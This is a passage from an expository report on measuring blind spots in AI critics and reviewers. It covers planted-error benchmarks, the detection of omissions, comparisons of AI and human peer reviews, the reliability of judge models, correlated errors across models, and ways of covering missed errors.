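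Recchia and colleagues scored two things separately: whether a model called a solution flawed, and whether it named the right flaw. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at judging whether a solution was flawed, but worse at naming the flaw. A test for blind spots should score whether the critic names the right flaw, because a critic can reject a faulty solution for the wrong reason.

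One of the hardest tests used arguments that gave the right verdict on a program but misidentified what was wrong with it. The best model explained the fault in the argument 40% of the time, and human annotators did so 26% of the time. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but testers can still give the items to new models and new human reviewers. However, the experts could mark only the errors they recognised.

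### Two tests with planted errors

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The errors came from a list of 62 categories, including statistical mistakes, measures that do not capture what they claim to, and unsupported conclusions about cause or about other groups of people. The first set proved too easy for current models, so Litvak made the errors subtler and deleted important information from some papers, in one case the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

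The best of the 11 systems, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. If the systems had missed errors independently, only about 0.02 errors would have been expected to escape all 11, so the seven were almost certainly a shared blind spot.

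Pooling the comments of all 11 systems also pools their false alarms, which Litvak did not count. The systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper, though many were presumably duplicates. Litvak used a language model to match comments to planted errors and checked only some of the results. Not all 100 planted errors were checked by hand either.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used a larger and more varied collection of 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight subject areas, including mathematics, genomics and econometrics. It tested the most capable models on 24 of these papers. The table compares GPT-5.5 reading the whole paper in one call with GPT-5.5 inside OpenAIReview, an open-source system that reads one passage at a time and keeps a running summary.

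| Error type | Example | One call | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | A reversed sign in an equation | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Claim | A statement that a higher prediction error is better | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning | A proof that assumes its own conclusion | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Experimental | Reporting only the most favourable run | 67.0% | 85.2% |
| All | | 59.8% | 71.6% |

The 71.6% recall was the highest of any setup. Pooling what six models found with OpenAIReview raised recall to 83.3%. The best setup still missed many errors in some fields, catching 92% of errors in econometrics papers but 46% in papers on computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are for computers.

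Some of the planted errors may not have been errors. A model wrote them, another filtered them, and one of the researchers then checked 40, judging 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. If the same proportions held across the full set, and OpenAIReview caught only valid errors, its recall on valid errors would be about 87% instead of 71.6%.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms on these papers either. Users of a public version voted on only 2.5% of its comments. Of their 690 votes, 283 were negative, and a language model classified 109 of the comments with negative votes as false alarms.

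Neither test can show whether a model inherited its blind spots, because neither Litvak nor Nguyen and colleagues gave the planted errors to human reviewers or compared a model before and after training on human critiques. A developer could add both steps to either test, but models may already have trained on Litvak's planted errors, which are public.

### Errors of omission

A deletion leaves no faulty sentence for a reviewer to point to. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models had trouble listing what was deleted from a document even when they could see both the original and the edited version. A critic usually sees only the edited version, so it must also work out what should be there.

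Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured this with notes of medical consultations. They took a correct note, changed one fact, and asked a model to score both versions against a transcript of the consultation. With eight different prompting and scoring methods, the model ranked the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the researchers had added or altered a fact. When they had removed one, it did so only 50% to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (Ties counted as half.)

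On single notes, the best of these methods flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the correct ones, so its flags were almost no help. Voting and rewording the prompt did not solve the problem. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, though it still missed most omissions. A multi-step version flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of correct notes, while a single-prompt version flagged 36.9% and 6.2%.

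A critic's tendency to overlook missing information may not come from people. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing draft messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive. In the study by Chauvin and colleagues, however, journal reviewers caught 20% of incompletely reported items. A developer who finds this blind spot in a critic should therefore check whether the base model had it too before blaming the reviewers.

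Deleting a fact to plant an error also takes more care than changing a number, because the same fact may appear elsewhere. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note 126 times, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. In most of the others, the fact was still present in some form or the note no longer read naturally. If a tester counts a failed deletion as an error, a critic that correctly flags nothing will appear to have missed one.

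Human-written notes, like human reviews, can be an incomplete answer key. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with the transcripts and found at least one significant discrepancy in every note. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy in the larger set. They therefore built their list of facts from the transcripts instead of the notes.

### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors can differ from those that authors make by accident. Relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, so a test with only planted bugs would have hidden some of the error types CriticGPT neglected. Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors written by a model may also be the kind that other models notice. Their filter generally kept an error only if something in the paper contradicted it, so it would have rejected many flaws that a reader can recognise only with outside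 knowledge.

Even if each planted error is realistic, the mix of error types may not be. OpenAIReview caught 47% of surface errors but more than 80% of claim and experimental errors. If the remaining errors were split equally between claims and experiments, its overall recall would be about 64% with surface errors at 54% of the total, and about 81% with surface errors at 10%.

Nobody knows the true mix of error types. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to check 2,500 published AI papers. The model flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, 54% of them in mathematics or formulas. These proportions depend on what the model could detect, just as SPOT's depend on what readers and authors reported.

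Litvak suggests correcting for this by dividing the number of errors the critic finds of each type by its recall for that type. If a critic finds five errors of a type that it catches 10% of the time, there are probably about 50. The method fails for a type that the critic never catches, because it finds none whether there are five or 500.

A developer can reduce these problems by reporting recall for each type and source of error instead of one total. If a critic catches most planted permission errors but few permission errors taken from bug reports, the planted ones are probably too easy.

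### Automatic judges

Most of these tests use a language model to judge whether a comment identifies a known error. This is fairly reliable when the model is given a description of the error. Zubeldia and colleagues used three judge models from different companies, and all three agreed on 93.5% of these decisions. On one paper, a researcher who had not seen the judges' verdicts agreed with 127 of 132. In the other five cases, the judges had counted an error as found when the researcher thought the system had missed it, so automatic judges may slightly overstate recall.

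Deciding whether an unexpected comment is valid is much harder, because the judge has no answer key. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked three judges about general comments on papers without planted errors, their verdicts correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, compared with at least 0.90 for known errors. A judge that doesn't understand a flaw may count a correct comment as a false alarm. A judge that shares the critic's misunderstanding may also accept a false alarm based on it.

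Using judges from several companies helps only where the judges have different blind spots. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that judges favoured models from their own company, but they note that their test could not detect a preference shared by all three judges.

The rule for matching comments to errors can also cause scoring mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the comment quoted the altered passage and a judge then accepted the explanation. That works for a reversed sign, but a correct comment about a deleted sentence has no altered passage to quote. Son and colleagues treated every comment that did not match a listed error as a false alarm, which penalises a critic for finding a real error that isn't on the list.

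Jayaram and colleagues had a person check every grade, which is practical for 29 errors but not for thousands. With a larger set, a developer can have people check a random sample of verdicts for each error type, along with all the comments where the base model and the trained critic seem to differ. These people should not come from the pool that trained the critic, or they may reject correct comments about errors that the pool doesn't recognise.

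## Comparing what AI and human reviewers raise and overlook

Comparisons of ordinary reviews show which points models and people raise when nobody tells them what is wrong, whereas tests with known errors measure whether a critic can find a particular flaw. If models simply copied human reviewers, both should raise similar points in similar proportions.

The AI reviewers in these comparisons are general-purpose models prompted to write a review. Their training data probably includes many published reviews, but the researchers did not fine-tune them on any.

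### Scientists rate both kinds of review

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the human reviews, and the manuscripts were online before review, so models could assess the same version as the human reviewers.

The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could read supplementary files, run the submitted code and search the web, though not the publishers' sites. The researchers split the human reviews into separate points. Human and AI reviewers made 2,960 points in total. A scientist who knew the field judged whether each point was correct, then how significant it was on a scale from 0 to 2, and then whether it came with enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and worst human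 review of each paper. The work took them 469 hours.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

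GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but its correct points were more often important. Its lead in the last column was statistically significant, while the other two models scored about the same as the best human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human review in 48.6% of cases.

Part of this advantage comes from the instructions, which limited the models to five major points, whereas human reviewers could also mention typos. The top-rated humans made more than twice as many points as GPT-5.2. Across all the ratings, 544 of their points passed all three checks, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's. These percentages also don't measure recall, because nobody knew how many flaws the papers contained.

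The ratings are uncertain. Two scientists independently rated 27 of the papers and agreed 86% of the time on whether a point was correct. But since they judged most points correct, they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. They agreed on significance only 60% of the time.

### How often reviewers make the same point

Kim and colleagues counted two points as a match if they made the same criticism of the same part of a paper. GPT-5.4 compared 65,704 pairs of points, and the researchers corrected the results for its error rate on 164 pairs with known answers.

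One AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points that a human reviewer had made, and a second human raised 25.8%. The models made about half as many points per review as the humans. They often commented on the same part of a paper as a human but made a different criticism. A single model commented on the same part of the paper for 64.2% of a human's points, compared with 43.8% for a second human.

About 26% of the models' points matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, and 48% passed all three checks. The models therefore raised many valid criticisms that none of the paper's human reviewers had written down.

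Adding models helped less than it would have if their coverage had been independent. Three independent reviewers who each covered 27.1% of the human points would together cover about 61%, but the three models covered only 46.3%. They also missed 41% of the human points that had passed all three checks.

When the researchers paired every point from one AI reviewer with every point from another, 21% of the pairs matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers. Some of this sevenfold gap comes from the length of the lists, because longer lists lower the match rate even when reviewers agree completely. If two reviewers make the same four points, 4 of the 16 pairs match, or 25%, but if they make the same nine points, 9 of the 81 pairs match, or 11%. The human figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 7.7%, because GPT-5.4 reported false matches about as often as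 people actually agreed.

A simulation of review panels for 53 of the papers gives a fairer comparison. In a panel of three humans, 45% of the points per paper (11.5 of 25.8) came from only one reviewer, compared with 24% (3.1 of 12.7) in a panel of three models. The models still repeated each other more than people did, but the difference was much smaller than sevenfold.

### Faults the scientists saw in AI reviews

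The scientists also left written comments, 260 of which described a specific weakness in an AI review. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 16 categories, and the five largest account for nearly three quarters of the 260 comments.

| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Did not know what the field accepts as normal | 54 |
| Was too harsh, or asked for work beyond the paper's scope | 46 |
| Claimed something was missing that the paper contained | 37 |
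| Repeated what other AI reviewers had raised | 28 |
| Was vague or wordy, or made no clear request | 24 |

Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air quality had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described such a correction and gave an equation for it. The researchers blame mistakes like this on how the models handle long material, since an agent that runs out of space summarises what it has read and can lose details. Less common faults included citing evidence published after the manuscript (9 comments) and misquoting or inventing a quotation (5).

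In another case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper because some of the material needed to reproduce its result was unpublished. The scientist who rated this criticism explained that researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, keep such material internal and nobody expects them to publish it.

Kim and colleagues describe these as weaknesses that humans do not share, but they give no comparable count of human reviewers' faults. The largest category may also include valid criticisms, because a whole field can accept a mistaken practice. One scientist answered a criticism with "Unfortunately, still common for physics community." Another doubted that machine learning researchers still cared much about statistical rigour. Both comments count against the AI reviewer, although its criticisms may have been right. A critic fine-tuned on reviews from these fields would learn to leave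 such points out. Scientists in the field might then consider it better calibrated, even though it had inherited one of their blind spots.

Another 132 comments described specific strengths. The most common was checking statistics and methods (45 comments), followed by reading the submitted code (28). One scientist was impressed that a model had compared a paper's equations with its code, and admitted not doing this regularly because it takes so long. Errors that appear only in the code are therefore a likely blind spot for human reviewers, one that these models do not share.

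### Novelty and writing

Other researchers have compared the subjects that people and models criticise, without matching individual points.

In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) had eight models review nearly 700 papers rejected from the 2021 to 2024 ICLR conferences. They compared these reviews with the summary that a senior reviewer writes to explain each decision, adding details from the individual human reviews. A language model labelled each strength and weakness by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by the quality at issue, such as validity, clarity or novelty.

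The researchers measured agreement with F1 scores, where 1 means that a model and the human reviewers criticised or praised the same qualities in the same papers. For criticisms of validity, the three models they report in most detail each scored 0.95. For criticisms of novelty, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini each scored 0.12, and Llama-405B scored 0.01. For praise of novelty, all three scored 0.66. The models often praised a paper's originality but seldom questioned it.

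The models criticised novelty far less often than the ICLR reviewers did, so they cannot have picked up this blind spot by copying them. A more likely cause is that each model received only the paper, and judging novelty requires knowledge of earlier work. The models were also too lenient. Even GPT-4o, the strictest, recommended rejecting only 28% of these rejected papers. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so newer models with web search may do better.

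Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms than the humans did to clarity (how well a paper is written and organised), even though the instructions asked them to assess it. GPT-5.4's share was 15.0 percentage points below the human share, and GPT-5-mini's was 20.4 points below. Several models devoted a larger share than the humans did to whether others could reproduce the work, with GPT-4.1-mini 13.1 points above the human share.

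A model can devote a smaller share of its comments to a topic than a human reviewer does and still make as many comments on it, because most of the models wrote reviews two to three times as long as the human ones. If a person makes eight criticisms and a model makes twenty, and each includes two about clarity, then clarity accounts for 25% of the person's criticisms and 10% of the model's.

Across all subjects, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were relatively close to the human profile, while GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B were further from it. In this comparison, newer models were sometimes more like human reviewers than older ones.

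### The appendix

The latest models have moved away from human reviewers in at least one respect. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and GPT-6.1-Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on 800 recent conference papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. Each model had to review each paper in two short sentences, then name the sections that each criticism relied on.

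On papers submitted to ICLR 2027, 62.0% of the models' criticisms drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% of criticisms in human reviews for ICLR 2021 to 2024. Most of the models' appendix-based criticisms also cited the main text. One criticism, for example, was that an equation in the main text weighted a term by *T*, while the appendix gave its weight as 1.0. Criticisms based on the appendix alone made up 14.2% of the models' total and 4.4% of the human reviewers'.

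AI reviewers' focus on the appendix is recent. Fewer than 30% of GPT-5's criticisms involved the appendix, compared with around 60% to 70% for the two newer OpenAI models. GPT-6-Astra's share stayed above 50% whether the researchers used its web interface, a coding agent or direct access to the model, so the software around the model does not explain the result.

The comparison with people is less exact because the human reviews covered older papers whose appendices could be as short as 10 pages. Even so, the gap is large and suggests that human reviewers often miss errors deep in an appendix. The newer models may be able to catch these errors, but Ghosh and colleagues did not check whether the models' criticisms were correct.

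The models also rarely criticised a paper's opening pages, which explain the problem and why it matters, whereas human reviewers concentrated on the first five pages. Shin and colleagues similarly found that much older models paid little attention to how a paper related to earlier research. Newer models read more of each paper, but they may still accept its premise too easily.

Human reviews have begun to change as well. In ICLR reviews, 6% of criticisms involved the appendix in 2024, 11% in 2025 and 28% in 2026, when reviewers had access to the latest models. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that reviewers were relying on these models, though they note that the timing does not prove it. If they are right, recent "human" reviews already reflect the models' tendencies, and a critic trained on those reviews will partly imitate earlier models.

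### Seventy-two statistics projects

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 72 projects from a graduate statistics course at the University of Michigan. In each project, students fitted a model of a hidden process, such as the spread of a disease, to real data. About five students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked their comments and added more.

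Four agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed the same projects. They could read and run the code but had no internet access. One worked without special instructions, and the others had checklists or extra steps. Two other agents then matched the AI reviewers' points to those of the human reviewers. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 231 matches and judged 75% clearly right, 18% debatable and 7% wrong.

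Each agent raised between 31% and 34% of the issues in the human reviews. Together, the four agents missed 271 issues, or nearly half. Four independent reviewers who each raised a third would have missed only about 20%, so the agents shared many of their misses, probably because they all used the same underlying model.

About 84% of the points from the agent without special instructions had no human counterpart. Many concerned code that ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing:

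- In one disease model, the number of people losing immunity depended on how many were infected, when it should have depended on how many had recovered. All four agents found this.
- Another project compared a disease model with and without immigration, but its code never rebuilt the model after adding immigration, so it had almost certainly run the same model twice. Only the agent without special instructions found this.
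- In a third project, the code used the total number of infected people where it needed the number of new cases. The human reviewers suspected that something was wrong with the model's treatment of noise, but only the agents identified the cause.

The 84% probably includes some mistaken points, because the researchers checked the agents' reviews for only one of the four semesters and assumed the rest were similarly plausible.

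The 271 issues that only people raised were of a different kind:

| Subject | Issues missed by all four agents |
|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 |
| Interpretation of statistical results | 77 |
| Presentation and figures | 60 |
| How to improve the model | 40 |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 |

For example, one project found that many values of a parameter fitted the data about equally well, and took this as a sign of problems with the fitting procedure. A human reviewer pointed out that the data might not determine the parameter. Another reviewer looked into a sudden jump in COVID-19 cases and found a news report that a single facility had submitted a backlog of about 12,000. The agents could not have found that report without internet access, so their failure to mention the backlog is weak evidence about their ability.

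Checklists changed what the agents looked for but not how much their findings overlapped with those of human reviewers. Agents with a checklist often noticed when a project had not compared its model with a simpler one, while the agent without a checklist was better at finding bugs in the code. One agent wrote new instructions for itself as it went from project to project, and later rejected a comparison between models for a faulty reason. Lee and colleagues trace this mistake to a rule the agent may have taken from its own notes. Critics can therefore pick up blind spots and mistakes from written guidance as well as from training.

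### What the differences say about copying

A model that simply copied human reviewers would often question a paper's novelty and writing and seldom mention its appendix or code. The models in these studies did roughly the opposite, which is evidence that they weren't simply copying. But the researchers' choices also shaped the results. Lee and colleagues let their agents run code, for example, and Kim and colleagues told theirs to report only major problems.

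AI and human reviewers could still share a blind spot even if they tend to raise and overlook different things. These comparisons begin with points that a person or a model raised, so they leave out any error that both overlooked.

Ecologists estimate an animal population from the overlap between two rounds of trapping, and the same method can be used to estimate how many issues human and AI reviewers both miss. Suppose people raise 30 valid issues in a set of papers, a model raises 40, and 12 of these are the same. The model has found 40% of the human issues (12 of 30). If it also found 40% of all issues, there are about 100 in total, and people and the model both missed 42 of them. But this assumes that the model is as likely to find an issue that people missed as one they caught. If the papers contained another 50 errors that neither could recognise, the three counts and the estimate would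 stay the same. Measuring what both miss therefore requires errors established in some other way, such as planted ones.

None of these studies compared a model before and after fine-tuning on reviews. Such training would probably shift a model's focus towards the subjects reviewers discuss. It could help with novelty and writing, where people raise points that models tend to omit. But it could also teach a model to ignore appendices and code, especially if developers leave appendices out of the training papers, as Idahl and Ahmadi did.

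A developer can look for this shift without planting any errors by having the base model and the fine-tuned critic review the same papers, then labeling the section and subject of every comment. If, say, 60% of the base model's comments draw on the appendix but only 10% of the critic's do, the critic has learned to pass over appendices as the human reviewers did. The developer can then plant errors in some appendices and ask the critic to check them, to see whether it can still find errors there.

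### Why agreement with people is a poor yardstick

As the example of Critics A and B showed, a score based on agreement with human reviews counts a critic's extra discoveries as false alarms. In the data from Kim and colleagues, 26% of the models' points matched no human review and would be counted this way, but scientists judged 82% of those points correct. Of the points that did match a human review, 84% were correct. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, so agreement with a human reviewer was almost no help in telling whether a point was right.

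Even a good reviewer will repeat few of another reviewer's points. A second human raised only 26% of the first one's points, so a model that raises 27% agrees with the first reviewer about as much as another human does. A much higher score might mean that the model is more perceptive, or that it has learned to predict common complaints.

The agent's agreement score also depends on how thorough the human reviewers were. In the statistics projects, the agent without special instructions used the same model throughout, and it matched about 2.1 of the issues humans raised per project in both the first and the last semester. But students and their instructor raised about 5.8 issues per project in the first semester and about 8.9 in the last, so the agent's score fell from 37% to 24%.

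Newer models can appear worse than older ones in the same way. Kim and colleagues' benchmark measures what share of the best human points a model recovers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 13.9%, down from 37.7% for Gemini 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.4 recovered 26.6%, down from 32.3% for GPT-5.2. Both newer models also made fewer points per paper. When the researchers raised the limit from 5 points to 15, GPT-5.4 recovered 42.3%, and the share of its points that passed all three checks rose slightly. A model can therefore score low because it reported fewer points, even if it was able to find more.

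That benchmark avoids part of the problem because a judge model rates each of the AI reviewer's points on its merits, whether or not a person made the same point. Kim and colleagues argue that people and models should both be assessed this way, with neither as the standard for the other. Such an assessment still depends on the judge, and human raters may excuse a flaw that their field accepts, as some of the scientists' comments suggest. A developer can ask raters to separate wrong criticisms from correct ones about something their field tolerates, and have a statistician or another outsider look at the second group.

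Human reviews are still useful for finding what a critic misses. If experts confirm a human criticism that the critic left out, the critic has missed a real problem, as the four agents did with many errors of interpretation. A developer can add these criticisms to a test set, along with confirmed ones that only a model raised, so that the test covers problems found by either humans or models.

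## Covering the errors a critic still misses

Once tests show which types of error a critic misses, a developer can train the critic on examples of those errors, instruct it to check for them, add a second critic, or leave them to human reviewers. A developer who can't retrain the critic has to start with the instructions.

### Adding the missing examples

A developer can have people or models plant the missing error type in sound work, then train the critic to name it. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In Tsui's experiment, training on about 5,000 examples containing corrections largely fixed the models' failure to correct their own mistakes. But training on planted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out the types of bug that were rarely planted.

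Models can plant errors with little human effort, provided the results are filtered. In the method Nguyen and colleagues used for their test, a program first finds the equations, proofs and claims where an error could go. A model rewrites one of these passages and explains why the new version is wrong. Automatic checks discard edits that change nothing or break the file, and a second model discards those that look like typos or leave the paper correct. The first model's explanation could serve as the critique in training data.

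At the rates found in the hand-checked sample, 1,000 training examples would include about 50 that teach the critic to flag an error that isn't there and another 125 of doubtful value. Most of the bad examples in the sample were altered numbers or claims about results, so a developer could check examples of those kinds by hand first.

The choice of model to plant the errors also matters. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that a small supervisor model answered correctly but a larger student model got wrong, even after training on correct answers. When the student trained on the supervisor's labels instead, it answered 42% of these questions correctly, apparently because the supervisor passed on knowledge that the student lacked. A developer should therefore plant errors with a model whose mistakes differ from the critic's. Bug reports and specialists can supply the types of error that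 no available model recognises.

For every program with a missing permission check, the training data should include a similar one that has the check. Otherwise the critic can do well in training by flagging any code that deals with permissions.

Adding new examples also reduces the old ones' share of the training data. If 50 of 1,000 training programs contain race conditions (faults that depend on which of two processes acts first), adding 1,000 programs about permissions cuts that share from 5% to 2.5%. The critic may then become more reluctant to report race conditions, so the developer has to retest every error type, not just the new one. A test of 20 types at the usual 5% significance level will show about one change by chance, so any drop is worth confirming on fresh errors before the developer acts on it.

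### Telling the critic what to check

In late 2025, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave every paper in its full review phase an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which cost less than a dollar per paper. It examined each paper in five stages, each with its own instructions: story (how the paper sets out its problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then merged the findings into a draft review, criticised the draft and revised it.

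To create a test for the system, a model planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy. The baseline was a single prompt that asked for a review.

| Error type | Single prompt | Stage for that type | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 69% | 76% |
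| Significance | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 61% | 64% |

Each stage caught more errors of its own type than the other stages did, which suggests the specific instructions helped. But some stages could also run code or search the web, and the full system used more computation than the single prompt, so the instructions may not explain the whole gain. The test also measured only recall, so it didn't count false alarms, which usually increase with longer lists of checks.

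The significance stage caught 82 of 154 errors, but the final review named only 69, so the system found at least 13 errors and then left them out. ProReviewer also logged errors that it left out of its review. A developer can guard against this by making the critic either include each finding in the review or give a reason for dropping it.

Instructions can also create blind spots. OpenAIReview, the system that did best in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, works through a fixed list of checks for each passage. To reduce false alarms, its instructions also exclude some categories, including references to later parts of the paper. This exclusion is usually sensible, but a model that follows it strictly could miss that a promised proof never appears.

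To find missing information, the critic should first list what the document ought to contain. Fox and colleagues tested models that did this with medical notes. For a research paper, an instruction such as "quote the sentence that explains how the main measure was calculated, or answer 'not found'" is likely to work better than asking whether anything is missing. If the critic answers "not found", it should search again, including the appendix and supplementary files, because AI reviewers often say something is missing when the paper contains it.

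A checklist covers only what its writer thought of. In the statistics projects that Lee and colleagues studied, the agent without a checklist was better at finding bugs in the code. Running one open-ended review alongside the checks takes little extra work and may catch errors the list leaves out.

### Pooling different critics

The evidence on pooling models seems contradictory. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, six models together caught 83.3% of the planted errors, while the best single model caught 71.6%. But when Kim and colleagues compared reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, the AI reviewers repeated one another more than the human reviewers did.

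Critics can often repeat each other and still catch some of each other's misses. In the data from Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and a group of four smaller models all commented on the same 9.4 paragraphs per paper, on average. GPT-5.5 also commented on 6.4 paragraphs per paper that none of the others mentioned, while Claude added only 0.7. Claude was the second-best model on its own, with a recall of 68.1%, but adding it to the others would have produced few new comments.

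Pooling the critics also helped much less than it would have if they had been independent. The six models individually caught 33% to 71.6% of the errors, so if their misses had been unrelated, together they would have caught about 99%. Shared blind spots probably explain part of the shortfall, though some errors were harder for every model and some of the planted ones may not have been errors.

The five-point limit on each AI review in the *Nature* comparison explains part of the repetition. For example, a paper might have ten errors, numbered from most to least obvious. One model can find errors 1 to 7, and another can find errors 1 to 5, 8 and 9. If each reports only the five most obvious errors it finds, both report errors 1 to 5. Without the limit, they would report nine different errors between them.

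Two other systems that Nguyen and colleagues tested report only 5 to 10 priority comments per paper, and both had low recall. One, called 'coarse, caught 20.7% of errors using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while OpenAIReview caught 55.8% with the same model. Nguyen and colleagues think the focus on priorities is the likely reason. It can't be the whole explanation, because a single call to DeepSeek caught 31.0%, and in a separate test such calls produced only 3.7 comments per paper. Still, a team that pools critics should combine their full lists before shortening the result.

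#### Keep the comments that only one critic makes

A majority vote would remove many of the comments that make pooling worthwhile. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), for example, 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

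A team should therefore check each comment against the work, by running a test or reading the quoted line, instead of counting how many critics made it. Using another model to do this is risky. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers and found that each gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after they controlled for accuracy. A judge might similarly favour comments from the critic most like itself and discard those from the critic that adds the most.

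#### Choosing a second critic

Critics from different companies may still make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies. Goel and colleagues had found the same trend with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of it.

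More recent work points the same way. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes on whether one sentence follows from another. (A family is a series of related models, such as Qwen or Gemma.)

Running or retraining the same model again adds even less variety. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), errors in repeated answers from one model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds, which set the random choices in training. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The second judge added only about a tenth as much as an independent judge would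 have.

Models from different families can still make similar mistakes, though. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The experiment also compared ways of replacing a single judge with a multi-stage check. The switch gained 10 points where the check's errors were least like the judge's and 3 points where they were most alike, but the comparison covered only six setups.

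These studies measure wrong answers to set questions, whereas a critic's blind spot is an error it fails to mention, so their figures are only a rough guide. A developer can get a better guide by planting errors and measuring how many of the first critic's misses each candidate for second critic catches. If the first critic catches 70% of errors, a second that catches 60% of errors overall but a fifth of the first's misses raises the total to 76%. A candidate that catches 50% overall but two fifths of the misses raises it to 82%, so it is the better choice.

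### What people do with a critique

People can catch some of the errors that all the available critics miss. When Nguyen and colleagues pooled comments from human reviewers and three AI systems, people had written 39% of the comments but 80% of those about novelty and other concerns with the paper as a whole. But people may search differently after seeing a critique, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether this helps.

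Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review one of two code changes, each with three planted bugs. Some developers saw a comment from an earlier reviewer that correctly identified one of the bugs. The researchers recorded who found the other bug of that type and who found the bug of a different type.

In the first change, the comment was about a missing check for empty input values, which reviewers rarely look for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second missing check, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. In the second change, the comment was about a logic mistake, which reviewers normally look for, and seeing the comment made no significant difference. A comment can evidently remind people of a type of mistake they know about but don't usually consider.

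Spadini and colleagues found no evidence that the comments distracted people from other bugs. In the first change, however, 67% of those who saw the comment found the other type of bug, compared with 82% of those who didn't see it. The groups were so small that this gap could easily have arisen by chance, but it could also reflect a real loss that would matter to a team.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested complete AI reviews instead of single comments. In their study, 29 developers wrote 72 reviews of small programs with planted problems. They wrote some reviews alone and started others from a GPT-4 review, which had identified 42% of the planted problems on average. The median share of problems found was 50% in both cases.

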